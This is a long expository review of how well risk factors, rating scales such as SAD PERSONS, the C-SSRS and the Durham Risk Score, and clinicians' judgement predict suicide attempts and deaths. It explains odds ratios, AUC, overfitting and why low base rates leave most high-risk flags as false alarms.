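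For a given odds ratio, a yes/no marker can find more future patients only by wrongly flagging more people who stay healthy. Epidemiologists regard oestrogen replacement therapy without a second hormone as a strong risk factor for cancer of the womb lining, with an odds ratio of about 3. A marker of that strength that flags 10% of people who stay healthy finds only 25% of future patients. To find 80% of future patients, it must flag 57% of people who stay healthy. A marker that finds 80% of future patients with a 5% false-positive rate needs an odds ratio of (80/20) × (95/5), or 76.

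No single risk factor for suicide comes near that in the pooled research. Even self-injury without intent to die, the strongest predictor of attempts in the review of past self-injury, had an odds ratio of 4.27. A yes/no factor with that odds ratio can't have an AUC above 0.67, however common it is.

### Larger samples make a weak factor certain, not useful

Researchers usually judge whether a risk factor is real by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the factor had no association with the outcome. This probability depends on both the strength of the association and the number of people in the study. The uncertainty of an odds ratio comes from the four cells of the table, a, b, c and d:

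standard error of ln(OR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Suppose a team compares 110 people who attempted suicide with 110 who did not, and finds some factor in 30 of the first group and 22 of the second. A second team runs the same comparison with 11,000 people in each group and finds the same proportions. Every count is now 100 times as large, so the standard error is a tenth as large.

| People in each group | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value | AUC |
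|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 11,000 | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) | about 10⁻³⁶ | 0.54 |

The first team can't rule out chance, while the second has very strong evidence that the difference is real. In both studies, though, the factor is present in 27% of one group and 20% of the other. The large study makes it more certain that the factor is weak, but a clinician who learns that a patient has it can't judge that patient's risk any better than after the small study.

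Genetics provides real examples because its studies are large enough to detect small effects. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) estimated how accurately established genetic variants separate patients from healthy people. Two variants linked to prostate cancer had p-values of around 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴, but together they reached an AUC of only 0.56, the same as the lowest pooled AUC for suicide. Nine variants linked to cholesterol, one with a p-value of 10⁻²⁹, added nothing to the AUC of 0.80 that ordinary risk factors gave for heart disease and stroke.

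A factor can also remain significant after adjustment and still improve prediction very little. Pepe and colleagues reanalysed two blood markers for pancreatic cancer. After they adjusted for the first marker, the second had an odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002). At a 5% false-positive rate, the first marker detected 68% of the cancers and the two together detected 71%. Papers on suicide often report that a factor "independently predicts" attempts, which usually means its adjusted odds ratio was significant. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the factor would change which patients a clinician flags.

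### Suicidal ideation as a test for suicide

Suicidal ideation is a harder case for this argument than age or income, because it is the warning sign that clinicians ask about most directly. In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) treated it as a yes/no test. They collected 71 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The 29 cohort studies and 42 case-control studies covered nearly 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The review excluded studies that established ideation only after the death, by reconstructing the person's state of mind, because knowing about the suicide could bias such accounts.

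| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Non-psychiatric settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 71 | 58 | 13 |
| Odds ratio | 3.41 | 3.23 | 3.86 |
| Sensitivity | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 86% | 81% | 96% |
| PPV (cohort studies only) | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The odds ratio of 3.41 is more than twice the pooled figure for self-injurious thoughts and behaviours as predictors of death. Even so, 59% of the people who died had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed. Some may have concealed it, and others may have developed it later. The PPV was 1.7% over an average follow-up of 9.1 years, low largely because suicide is rare.

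McHugh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.676 from a curve fitted through all the studies. Averaging the pooled sensitivity and specificity gives 0.635, which is the better guide for a clinician who has only a patient's yes or no about suicidal thoughts. A yes also changes the odds of suicide more than a no does. Expressed ideation multiplies the odds by about 2.9 (41% divided by 14%), while its absence multiplies them by about 0.7 (59% divided by 86%). A patient in distress who denies suicidal thoughts is therefore only modestly safer than the average patient in the same clinic, and the reviewers warn clinicians not to be reassured by the denial.

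They had expected ideation to be both more sensitive and more specific outside psychiatry, where people have fewer other problems that could obscure the link with suicide. Instead, specificity was higher but sensitivity was less than half as high, and the odds ratio did not differ significantly. The table for an odds ratio of 10 shows the same pattern. In general practice or the army, few people express suicidal thoughts, so the sign wrongly flags few survivors but misses almost four in five of those who die. On a psychiatric ward, many patients express them, so the sign identifies more of those who die but also flags many more survivors. Across the studies, the share of participants who expressed ideation was the main explanation for differences in sensitivity.

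The studies behind these averages vary widely. Their odds ratios ran from 0.28 to 81, and the reviewers calculate that the true value in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.42 to 28. Studies with weaker reporting tended to find stronger associations (4.41 against 2.70), though this difference could be due to chance. The details of what people say may also matter. In four studies that recorded suicide plans or threats, the odds ratio was 8.51. This is the review's most promising result for prediction, but it rests on only four studies, and probably fewer of the people who die by suicide have expressed plans or threats than have had suicidal thoughts of any kind.

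The method of pooling matters even more here than in the review of past self-injury. Adding up the participants of all 71 studies would give an odds ratio of about 20. This is because over 90% of the participants come from two huge non-psychiatric studies, in which hardly anyone expressed ideation, while most of the deaths probably come from psychiatric studies. McHugh and colleagues instead averaged the odds ratios of the separate studies.

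They conclude that clinicians should keep asking about suicidal thoughts, because a patient who expresses them is communicating distress that deserves a response. That reason holds whether or not the patient's answer predicts suicide.

### Weak predictors can be causes worth treating

A weak risk factor can still matter for prevention. Suppose that half of a population of 100,000 has some treatable problem, and that their yearly risk of a suicide attempt is 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for everyone else. The half with the problem will make 600 of the year's 1,000 attempts. The problem is almost useless as a predictor, with an odds ratio of 1.5 and an AUC of 0.55. But if it causes the extra risk and treatment removes that risk completely, treating everyone who has it would prevent 200 attempts, a fifth of the total.

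A much stronger factor can account for a smaller share of attempts if few people have it. If 1% of the same population has a condition that raises the risk tenfold, from 0.8% to 8%, curing all 1,000 people would prevent 72 of 872 attempts, or 8%. Epidemiologists call this share the population attributable risk, and *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* uses it alongside the odds ratio to judge the same markers for both prevention and screening. Hingorani describes the related "prevention paradox", in which most cases of a disease arise among the many people at near-average risk rather than the few at high risk. In the extreme case, a cause that affects everyone equally has an AUC of exactly 0.5 because it can't distinguish one person from another, but removing it might prevent more deaths than any other measure.

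The calculation for the treatable problem assumes that the problem causes the extra attempts, which neither an odds ratio nor an AUC can establish. People with the problem may differ from others in ways that account for those attempts, in which case treating it would prevent none of them. A factor can also be impossible to change and still help predict attempts. A past suicide attempt, for example, is among the better predictors of another.

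Establishing causation usually takes a randomized trial, and even a factor that classifies people poorly can help researchers run one. Pepe and colleagues point out that a factor that triples risk can identify a group in which prevention or a trial is more efficient. If 1% of a population attempts suicide in a year, a trial needs 10,000 untreated participants to observe about 100 attempts. In a group with a 3% rate, it needs about 3,300.

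## Rating scales, combined factors and clinicians' judgement

Clinicians usually weigh several factors together, and many hospitals have staff add up the answers on a rating scale. Researchers have checked many of these combined assessments against later suicide attempts and deaths. Most predict better than a typical single factor, but usually only slightly.

### Items, weights and a cut-off

SAD PERSONS, a 1983 scale for teaching medical students, has ten items whose initials spell its name: sex, age, depression, previous attempt, ethanol (alcohol) abuse, rational thinking loss, social supports lacking, organized plan, no spouse, and sickness. Each item that applies adds one point, and patients who reach a chosen total count as high risk.

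Other scales give some items more points than others. Researchers can also estimate the weights from data by logistic regression, which fits the formula

ln(odds of the outcome) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the patient has the factor and 0 otherwise, and each b is the logarithm of that factor's odds ratio when the other factors stay the same. Fitted weights may add little to a simple points score. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, by Nathan Kimbrel and colleagues, describes a 23-item checklist that gives two points to each of four items and one point to each of the rest. In 17,244 participants in a national survey, the checklist had an AUC of 0.92 with these points and 0.91 with regression weights.

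Researchers often set the cut-off at the score where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. If they find that score in the same patients they use to report accuracy, the reported accuracy will be somewhat too high, because the cut-off fits chance patterns in that sample.

### High-risk and lower-risk patients over five years

The fullest test of such categories up to 2016 is *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, by Matthew Large and colleagues. It covers 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients, or people assessed after self-harm, and used at least two factors besides age and sex to define a high-risk group. The studies included 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high for high-risk patients as for lower-risk patients. Over an average of about five years, 5.5%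 of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others.

The pooled sensitivity was 56% and the specificity 79%, so 44% of the deaths occurred among lower-risk patients. These patients had a low death rate but made up nearly four-fifths of all patients. A hospital that offered follow-up care only to the high-risk group would have left out almost half of the people who later died.

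Averaging the sensitivity and specificity gives an AUC of about 0.68, while an odds ratio of 4.84 on a continuous score corresponds to about 0.73. Cutting a score into two categories would explain most of that gap. When researchers cut a bell-shaped score with an AUC of 0.73 at the best point, its AUC falls to about 0.67, because a patient one point above the cut-off then counts the same as a patient ten points above it. The Durham checklist loses accuracy in the same way. Sorting people into six risk groups barely lowered its AUC, from 0.92 to 0.91, but using a single cut-off lowered it to 0.84.

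The odds ratio of 4.84 is probably too high. After a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias, it fell to 3.18, and a yes/no category of that strength can't have an AUC above 0.64. A fixed-effect analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.60. The reviewers' choice of cut-offs may also have raised the estimate, because when a study reported several, they took the one with the highest suicide rate in the high-risk group. Extra care for high-risk patients may have lowered the odds ratio by preventing some of the predicted deaths. Results ranged from 1.02 to 37, so a hospital adopting a scale could not assume it would achieve the average.

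### Hundreds of candidate factors and 19 deaths

More than half of the 53 samples in that review came from studies that Large and colleagues call exploratory. Researchers in these studies looked for factors that distinguished the patients who died by suicide, built a model from those factors, and tested the model on the same patients. The exploratory studies examined 67 factors on average, while half of all the studies in the review had 27 suicides or fewer.

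A search like this leads to overfitting, which means that the model partly describes coincidences in its sample. One German team examined 272 variables in 5,351 hospital admissions for schizophrenia, which included 19 suicides. Even if none of the variables had a real link with suicide, about 14 should pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A trait that a few of the 19 happened to share can look like a strong risk factor, and including it in the model then only adds noise to predictions for new patients. The risk factors in the same team's model for depressive psychosis, built on 33 suicides, included having more siblings and not being constipated. Either might really be linked to suicide, but 33 deaths are too few to tell.

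The review's 24 validation samples had nearly the same pooled odds ratio as its 29 exploratory samples (4.68 and 5.13), although models that fit coincidences should do worse in new patients. The validation studies mostly tested other scales, such as the Suicide Intent Scale, which rates how strongly a person intended to die in an attempt, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy any particular model lost. At least six of the validation studies also chose their cut-off from the patients they were testing. External validation is stricter because researchers fix the items, weights and cut-off first, then test them on people and places not used to build the model.

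### The Columbia scale in an emergency department

*Instruments to assess suicide risk* (Andreotti, Ipuchima and colleagues, 2020) lists the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation and the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) among the most common instruments. In the short screening version of the C-SSRS, an interviewer rates the patient's suicidal thoughts over the past month from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan) and asks separately about suicidal behaviour in the past three months. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* (Lindh, Waern and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier researchers had tested the C-SSRS mainly in young Americans.

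In a much larger test, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*) used the national register of deaths to follow 18,684 consecutive patients from Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. The best cut-off for the rating of suicidal thoughts was 3, with a specificity of 76% at each follow-up.

| Time since screening | Suicides | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity at 3 or more |
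|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13 | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.86) | 57% |
| 1 month | 30 | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.79) | 54% |
| 1 year | 107 | 0.62 (0.52 to 0.72) | 41% |

The scale seems to predict suicide better over a week than over a year, which would make sense for a rating of recent thoughts, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Bjureberg and colleagues report an interval of 54% to 59% for the sensitivity at one week, which is too narrow for a sample with only 13 deaths. If the scale had flagged 7 of those 13 patients, the interval would run from about 25% to 81%. About a fifth of the patients also lacked a complete rating, so the team estimated the missing answers statistically.

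Staff immediately admitted half of the patients who scored 3 or more, which may have prevented some deaths and made the scale look less accurate, but other studies found similar results. Kimbrel and colleagues cite two of them. In one, by Randall and colleagues, the C-SSRS had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts and 0.68 for suicide. In the other, none of four common instruments, including the C-SSRS, had an AUC above 0.67 for attempts.

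### Three reviews with different pass marks

Reviewers disagree about how accurate a scale needs to be. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017) set a minimum standard of sensitivity above 80% and specificity above 50%. The reviewers excluded 14 of 35 studies because of a high risk of bias, and none of the 15 instruments in the remaining studies met the standard. The table shows some of their results, with likelihood ratios calculated from sensitivity and specificity.

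| Instrument | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD PERSONS | Attempt | 15% | 97% | 5.0 |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | Attempt | 97% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | Suicide | 89% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, current thoughts | Suicide | 53% | 83% | 3.1 |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, worst thoughts | Suicide | 80% | 78% | 3.6 |
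| Suicide item of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | Suicide | 80% | 70% | 2.7 |

SAD PERSONS misses 85% of the people who attempt suicide, while the Manchester rule flags 80% of those who don't. A scale rating patients' worst suicidal thoughts did much better, and it found more of the later suicides than a rating of current thoughts in the same 3,701 outpatients. It fell short of the review's standard partly because Runeson and colleagues also considered the lower end of the confidence interval. With only 30 suicides in the study, the scale would have had to flag 29 of them for the lower end to exceed 80%. The review therefore leaves open whether the scale is adequate. However, the original researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients, so their estimate that it flags 80% of suicides may be too high.

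A 2017 review by Carter and colleagues judged instruments by their positive predictive value (PPV). In the editorial *Suicide Risk Assessment*, Carter and Spittal give the review's PPVs as 5.5% for suicide and 26% for self-harm, or 16% for self-harm in the better studies. As rules of thumb, they suggest a PPV above 80% before clinicians use a high-risk label to decide who gets a treatment, and a likelihood ratio above 10. Hardly any scale could reach that PPV for an outcome as rare as suicide, so the likelihood ratio is a fairer measure of the scale itself.

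In the 30 studies covered by *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2022), most instruments had a positive likelihood ratio of 2 or less. A few exceeded 10, including a C-SSRS screener that reached 10.3 over the three months after patients left an emergency department. The Stockholm figures imply only about 2.3 at one week. The settings may explain much of the difference if the patients with the 10.3 result came from a general emergency department, where fewer patients have suicidal thoughts than in a psychiatric one. A likelihood ratio from one kind of clinic may therefore not hold in another.

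### Clinicians' own predictions

Clinicians can notice things that a checklist omits, such as a patient's manner or a sudden change in circumstances. A 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues covered studies in which clinicians predicted whether patients would harm themselves again. Pooled sensitivity was 31% and specificity was 85%, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.58.

Kimbrel and colleagues added up the patients in the same studies and calculated an AUC of 0.60. Of the 3,241 patients who harmed themselves again, clinicians had flagged 1,685, or 52%. They had also flagged 5,996 of the 19,258 who did not, or 31%. Both shares are higher than in the pooled analysis, so the AUC hardly changes. They are higher because large studies count for more in a simple total. By either method, clinicians did somewhat better than chance and about as well as one moderately good risk factor.

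These studies counted self-harm, so they don't show how well clinicians predict suicide. In the study by Randall and colleagues, clinicians' predictions had an AUC of 0.73 for attempts, a little above the C-SSRS. For suicide, their AUC was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.73, so their predictions could have been anywhere from worse than chance to fairly good.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, by Michelle Corke and colleagues, pooled ten samples that used clinical judgement and found an odds ratio of 4.7 for suicide (interval 2.1 to 10.9), close to the 4.84 for scales and statistical models. In some of the ten samples, the judgements came from researchers who rated patients without knowing who had died, rather than from the clinicians treating them. These results contradict the claim that experts predict suicide no better than chance,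 but they give little reason to think that clinicians predict much better than a checklist.

### More factors, mostly the same information

Corke and colleagues tested whether models with more factors predicted suicide better, using 102 models that covered 106,902 suicides. Models with more factors had higher odds ratios only when the analysis included machine-learning models, which used 26 factors on average. Among the 79 other models whose factors the reviewers could count, which averaged 6.5 factors, those with more factors did no better. Models with two or three factors did as well as larger ones.

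The models' pooled AUC was 0.79, but that figure doesn't estimate how they would perform in new patients. The review deliberately left out validation studies, included machine learning, and used the cut-off with the highest odds ratio when a study offered several. The models were also inconsistent about marriage. Being married was a risk factor in three of them, and being divorced or unmarried was a risk factor in six.

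Comparing models from different studies shows only indirectly what an extra factor adds, because the studies differ in many other respects. Kimbrel and colleagues tested this more directly by adding items to the Durham checklist one at a time, starting with those that had the strongest support in earlier research, and recalculating the AUC in three samples.

| Items in the score | Survey sample 1 | Survey sample 2 | Veterans |
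|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (past suicide attempt) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the two large survey samples, adding the other 16 items to the first seven raised the AUC by only 0.02 or 0.03. The second item, a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, added 0.01 at most. Many people who have attempted suicide have also been in hospital, so it largely identifies the same people as the first item. The later items seem to help more among the veterans, but only ten veterans attempted suicide. With so few, changing the rank of one or two people can change the AUC noticeably, so overfitting is most likely in this sample.

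### Three models with better results

The reported AUCs for three models of suicide attempts are well above those of most scales. The oldest model comes from *Twelve Month Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Suicide Attempts*, in which Borges, Nock and colleagues analysed household interviews with 108,705 adults in 21 countries. They built four indices to distinguish people who had made an attempt from others who had seriously considered suicide in the past year. The indices covered planned and unplanned attempts in richer and poorer countries, and their AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.80.

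Respondents reported these past attempts in the same interview as their unemployment, mental disorders and childhood adversities, so some of the supposed predictors may have followed the attempt or affected the person's memory of earlier years. Borges and colleagues call the results preliminary until someone tests the indices prospectively. They calculated AUCs for individual countries, and nearly half were 0.70 or lower. This was not external validation, because the same countries had supplied the data for the indices.

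An earlier risk index for US Army soldiers who had ever had suicidal thoughts placed more than 80% of suicide attempts in the top 10% of risk scores, but it relied on attempts that soldiers recalled in a survey. In *Assessment of a Risk Index for Suicide Attempts Among US Army Soldiers*, Zuromski, Bernecker and colleagues used official records to find attempts in the 18 to 45 months after the same survey. The top 10% of risk scores then accounted for 39% of attempts. Official records miss attempts that never reach a doctor, which may explain some of the drop, but using recalled attempts evidently made the earlier index look much better.

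The new index had an AUC of 0.78 among 3,649 soldiers. Its strongest predictors were suicidal thoughts in the past 30 days, signs of two or more mental disorders, and low rank. The team estimated its accuracy by cross-validation, in which researchers divide the sample into parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. This reduces the effect of overfitting but doesn't test the index outside that army and survey. The team also appears to have chosen the factors using the whole sample, which would make 0.78 slightly too high. Only 65 soldiers had a recorded attempt, so the estimates for individual factors are imprecise. For example, the odds ratio for junior enlisted rank, compared with officers, was 30, with an interval from 3 to 273.

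Zuromski and colleagues expect that a better set of questions and a shorter follow-up will improve prediction. The index does not cover soldiers who had reported no suicidal thoughts, and these soldiers made about three-quarters of the later attempts in the full survey.

The Durham Risk Score has the highest AUC, 0.92, measured in 18,024 people its developers had set aside for validation. Most of its items came from a first interview, and researchers asked about new attempts one to three years later, so the design was largely prospective. But 96% of the validation group came from the same national survey as most of the development group, divided at random. A random split can reveal overfitting to particular people, but not how the score performs in a different population or with different interviewers.

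A more serious problem is that interviewers asked some survey questions only at the second interview, after any new attempts had happened. These included questions about self-injury without intent to die and borderline personality disorder, the two items that raised the AUC most in the survey samples. Recurrent suicidal behaviour is one of the diagnostic criteria for that disorder, so an attempt during the follow-up could have contributed to the score used to predict it. Without the items from the second interview, the AUC was 0.86.

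The nearest thing to an external test is a separate study of 780 veterans, 37 of whom attempted suicide. The AUC was 0.82, even though the study had recorded only 15 of the 23 items. That is good for this field, but independent researchers still need to repeat the result in ordinary clinics.

| Model | How researchers learned of attempts | Main AUC | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Mental Health indices | Recalled in the same interview as the risk factors | 0.74 to 0.80 | None |
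| Army self-report index | Later official records | 0.78 | None |
| Durham Risk Score | Follow-up interviews, mostly | 0.92 | One small study of veterans: 0.82 |

### A fair range for combined models

Part of the Durham score's advantage comes from the people it was tested on. In a general-population sample, most people have few problems of any kind, so the minority with a history of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric treatment stand out. SAD PERSONS had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57 in earlier studies that Kimbrel and colleagues cite, but a close approximation of it reached 0.74 in their survey sample. The Durham score's own AUC fell to 0.82 among people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, who are more like the patients a clinician has to assess.

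A fair estimate of the AUC for traditional scales and models in patients is about 0.60 to 0.75. The C-SSRS, the Manchester rule and the high-risk categories in the 2016 meta-analysis mostly fall within this range. SAD PERSONS falls below it, and the Army and Durham models may exceed it if their results are replicated elsewhere. Single factors average about 0.58.

Some of that gain comes from choosing strong factors rather than combining them. In the Durham survey sample, the single question of whether a person had ever had suicidal thoughts gave an AUC of 0.72, while the version of SAD PERSONS that included this question and nine others gave 0.74.

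## Why most people flagged as high risk do not die by suicide

Combined models with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.75 miss many of the people who later die by suicide. A more accurate model would miss fewer, but most of the people it flagged would probably still survive the following year, because suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. A test can rank people very well and still produce mostly false alarms if few of them will have the outcome.

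### Bayes' rule in the year after discharge

The risk of suicide after a stay in a psychiatric hospital is among the highest known. Teismann and colleagues model this period using a pooled rate of 484 suicides per 100,000 patients per year, or 0.48%. They combine this with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, the pooled figures for high-risk categories in the 2016 meta-analysis. For 10,000 discharged patients, this gives the following result:

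| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 2,090 | 2,117 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 7,862 | 7,883 |
| Total | 48 | 9,952 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 27 out of 2,117, or about 1.3%. For each flagged patient who dies by suicide, about 77 flagged patients do not.

Bayes' rule gives the PPV without a table. The PPV is the share of patients who are flagged and die, divided by the share who are flagged at all:

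PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is 0.56 × 0.0048, or about 0.0027. The denominator is that same number plus the proportion of people who were flagged but survived, which is 0.21 × 0.9952, or about 0.209. Survivors outnumber deaths by 207 to 1 in this group, so 21% of the survivors is far more people than 56% of the deaths.

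The flag does carry some information. Flagged patients have a 1.3% risk and unflagged patients a 0.27% risk, a nearly fivefold difference.

The base rate is uncertain. The figure of 484 comes from a meta-analysis that averaged studies with very different follow-up lengths, some longer than ten years. Studies that followed patients for three months to a year found a rate of 654, which would mean about 57 false positives per correct flag instead of 77. The rate also varies between hospitals. In a new setting it could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 2,641, so the same test could give more than 400 false positives per correct flag in one hospital and about 14 in another.

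Patients who leave general hospitals can be at similar risk. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*, by Wang, Swaraj and colleagues, pooled studies of 248,005 people who had gone to emergency departments or general hospitals with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and found a suicide rate of 483 per 100,000 person-years after discharge. The table above would therefore apply to them almost unchanged.

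### A nearly perfect test in two populations

Teismann and colleagues quote the psychologist Craig Bryan, who makes the same point with an imaginary test that has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than any real test. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, the test's PPV is 96%. In the whole US population, where the rate is 13 per 100,000, its PPV is 1.3%.

The table below shows how Bryan's test and the ordinary high-risk category perform at four base rates. The one-week figure is for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital.

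| Base rate | PPV at 56% sensitivity, 79% specificity | PPV at 99% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.48% (a year after discharge) | 1.3% | 32% |
| 0.057% (a week after discharge) | 0.15% | 5.3% |
| 0.013% (US population, a year) | 0.03% | 1.3% |

A mediocre test used on discharged patients and a nearly perfect test used on the general public have the same positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.3%, so the PPV alone doesn't show whether a test is good. Accuracy still matters, since Bryan's test would raise the PPV among discharged patients from 1.3% to 32%, although about two out of three flags would still be false alarms.

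Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that a test needs a positive likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a person's estimated risk from 1% to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25%, and 99 to raise it to 50%. The high-risk category in the worked case has a ratio of 2.7.

They also give a formula for the relative risk, which is the risk of flagged people divided by the risk of everyone else:

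relative risk = (PPV − base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity)]

Suppose 1% of a population dies by suicide. For a test to flag half of those who die and be right about half of the people it flags, the flagged group would need 99 times the risk of the unflagged group. Fanshawe and Fazel note that epidemiologists rarely observe relative risks or likelihood ratios that large in any field.

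Rare outcomes also make risk factors hard to study. If 10% of people have a factor that doubles a 1% risk, researchers need more than 14,000 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A study that large can detect the risk factor, but the outcome is still just as rare among the patients a clinician sees.

### Ten times a very small risk

A relative risk can sound alarming even when the absolute risk is low. Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with a study of the ninth item of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The study used 207,265 questionnaires from 84,418 outpatients, most of them being treated for depression or another mental health problem.

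| Answer to the ninth item | Suicide within a year | Attempt, fatal or not, within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | about 1 in 3,000 (0.03%) | about 1 in 250 (0.4%) |
| Nearly every day | about 1 in 300 (0.3%) | about 1 in 25 (4%) |

People who had such thoughts nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who reported none, but about 299 out of 300 of them did not die by suicide within the year. The estimates for deaths are rough because only 46 patients died by suicide during the study. Clinicians saw the patients' answers, so some patients may have survived because of the care they received.

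Patients also chose "not at all" 22 times as often as "nearly every day". Even with a tenth of the risk, "not at all" would be followed by about twice as many suicides.

### Shorter windows contain fewer deaths

A clinician deciding whether to send someone home usually wants to know about the next few hours, days or weeks. Most patients who will die by suicide within a year are still alive after a week, so flagging them counts as a false positive for that week. Teismann and colleagues estimated how the numbers change over shorter periods if sensitivity and specificity stay at 56% and 79%.

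| Time since discharge | Suicide rate per 100,000 person-years | Share who die in the window | False positives per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,950 (first-week rate) | 0.008% | about 4,600 |
| 1 week | 2,950 | 0.06% | about 660 |
| 1 month | 2,060 | 0.17% | about 220 |
| 3 months | 1,132 | 0.28% | about 135 |
| 1 year | 484 | 0.48% | about 77 |

The first-week and first-month rates in the second column come from *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month*. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, points out that these rates are annualized. A rate of 2,950 per 100,000 person-years means that about 3% of patients would die by suicide in a year if the danger of the first week lasted all year. In the week itself, about 57 in 100,000 do (2,950 divided by 52). The danger is greatest just after discharge, but few deaths occur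 then because the period is so short.

*Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish national cohort with 3,695 suicides within 30 days of nearly 2.9 million discharges. That rate, 0.13%, is a little below the table's 0.17% and would give about 290 false positives per correct flag over a month.

The one-day row is the least certain, because Teismann and colleagues had no daily rate and used the weekly one. Finnish data suggest that this understates the risk in the first days at home, although they expected it to overstate the daily risk and so make 4,600 false positives per correct flag a cautious estimate. In the Finnish study of people hospitalized for depression, the suicide rate was 6,062 per 100,000 person-years in the first three days after discharge and 3,884 on days four to seven (Psychiatric News, 2024). Using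 the three-day rate lowers the estimate to about 2,300 false positives per correct flag, which is still far too many to guide a decision about one patient.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same regardless of the length of follow-up. The 56% and 79% come from studies that followed patients for about five years on average, and an assessment of someone's present state might work better over a week. The limited evidence available does not show a large improvement. At the first-week rate in the table, the Columbia scale's one-week results in Stockholm would mean about 740 false positives per correct flag. In another study, a Columbia screener reached a likelihood ratio of 10.3 over three months, which would still mean about 34 false positives per correct flag at the three-month rate.

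*Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* spreads the 5.5% suicide mortality of high-risk patients evenly over five years, which gives a still lower weekly risk of about 1 in 4,700. Even if some temporary state raised that risk tenfold, staff would have to supervise almost 500 people for a week to prevent one suicide, assuming supervision always worked. The even spread understates the risk in the first week after discharge, which is about 1 in 660 for a flagged patient in the modelled table.

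Clinicians' records also help little in predicting when a patient will die. Berge and colleagues studied all 140 adults in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving psychiatric inpatient care. At the last recorded consultation, doctors had noted an elevated risk for only 35 of them, although 30 records had no overall assessment. Those 35 died a median of 22 days after discharge, compared with 33 days for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Because the study included only people who died, it can't show how well doctors distinguish patients who will die by suicide from those who won't.

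### Rosen's warning and Pokorny's 4,800 veterans

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1954, when Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide to show the limits of predicting any rare event. MDedge's *The cult of the suicide risk assessment* quotes Rosen's objection that "it would be impossible to treat the prodigious number of false positives."

In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny tested whether suicide could be predicted among 4,800 patients admitted consecutively to the psychiatric wards of a Veterans Administration hospital. His team rated them on a wide range of instruments, including most of those earlier researchers had found predictive, then tracked who attempted suicide or died by it. In *Pokorny's complaint* (2017), Nielssen, Wallace and Large report the five-year results for one high-risk group, defined by a combination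 of risk factors.

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

Pokorny's sensitivity was 45%, the specificity 84% and the PPV 3.7%. The PPV is higher than the 1.3% in the worked case mainly because more people die by suicide in five years than in one. Pokorny also tried single items, factor scores and several discriminant functions, which are weighted sums designed to separate two groups. One of his scoring systems flagged 35 of 63 people who died by suicide, but it also flagged 1,206 who did not. Reanalysing the data with logistic regression, which suits a yes/no outcome better, did not solve the problem.

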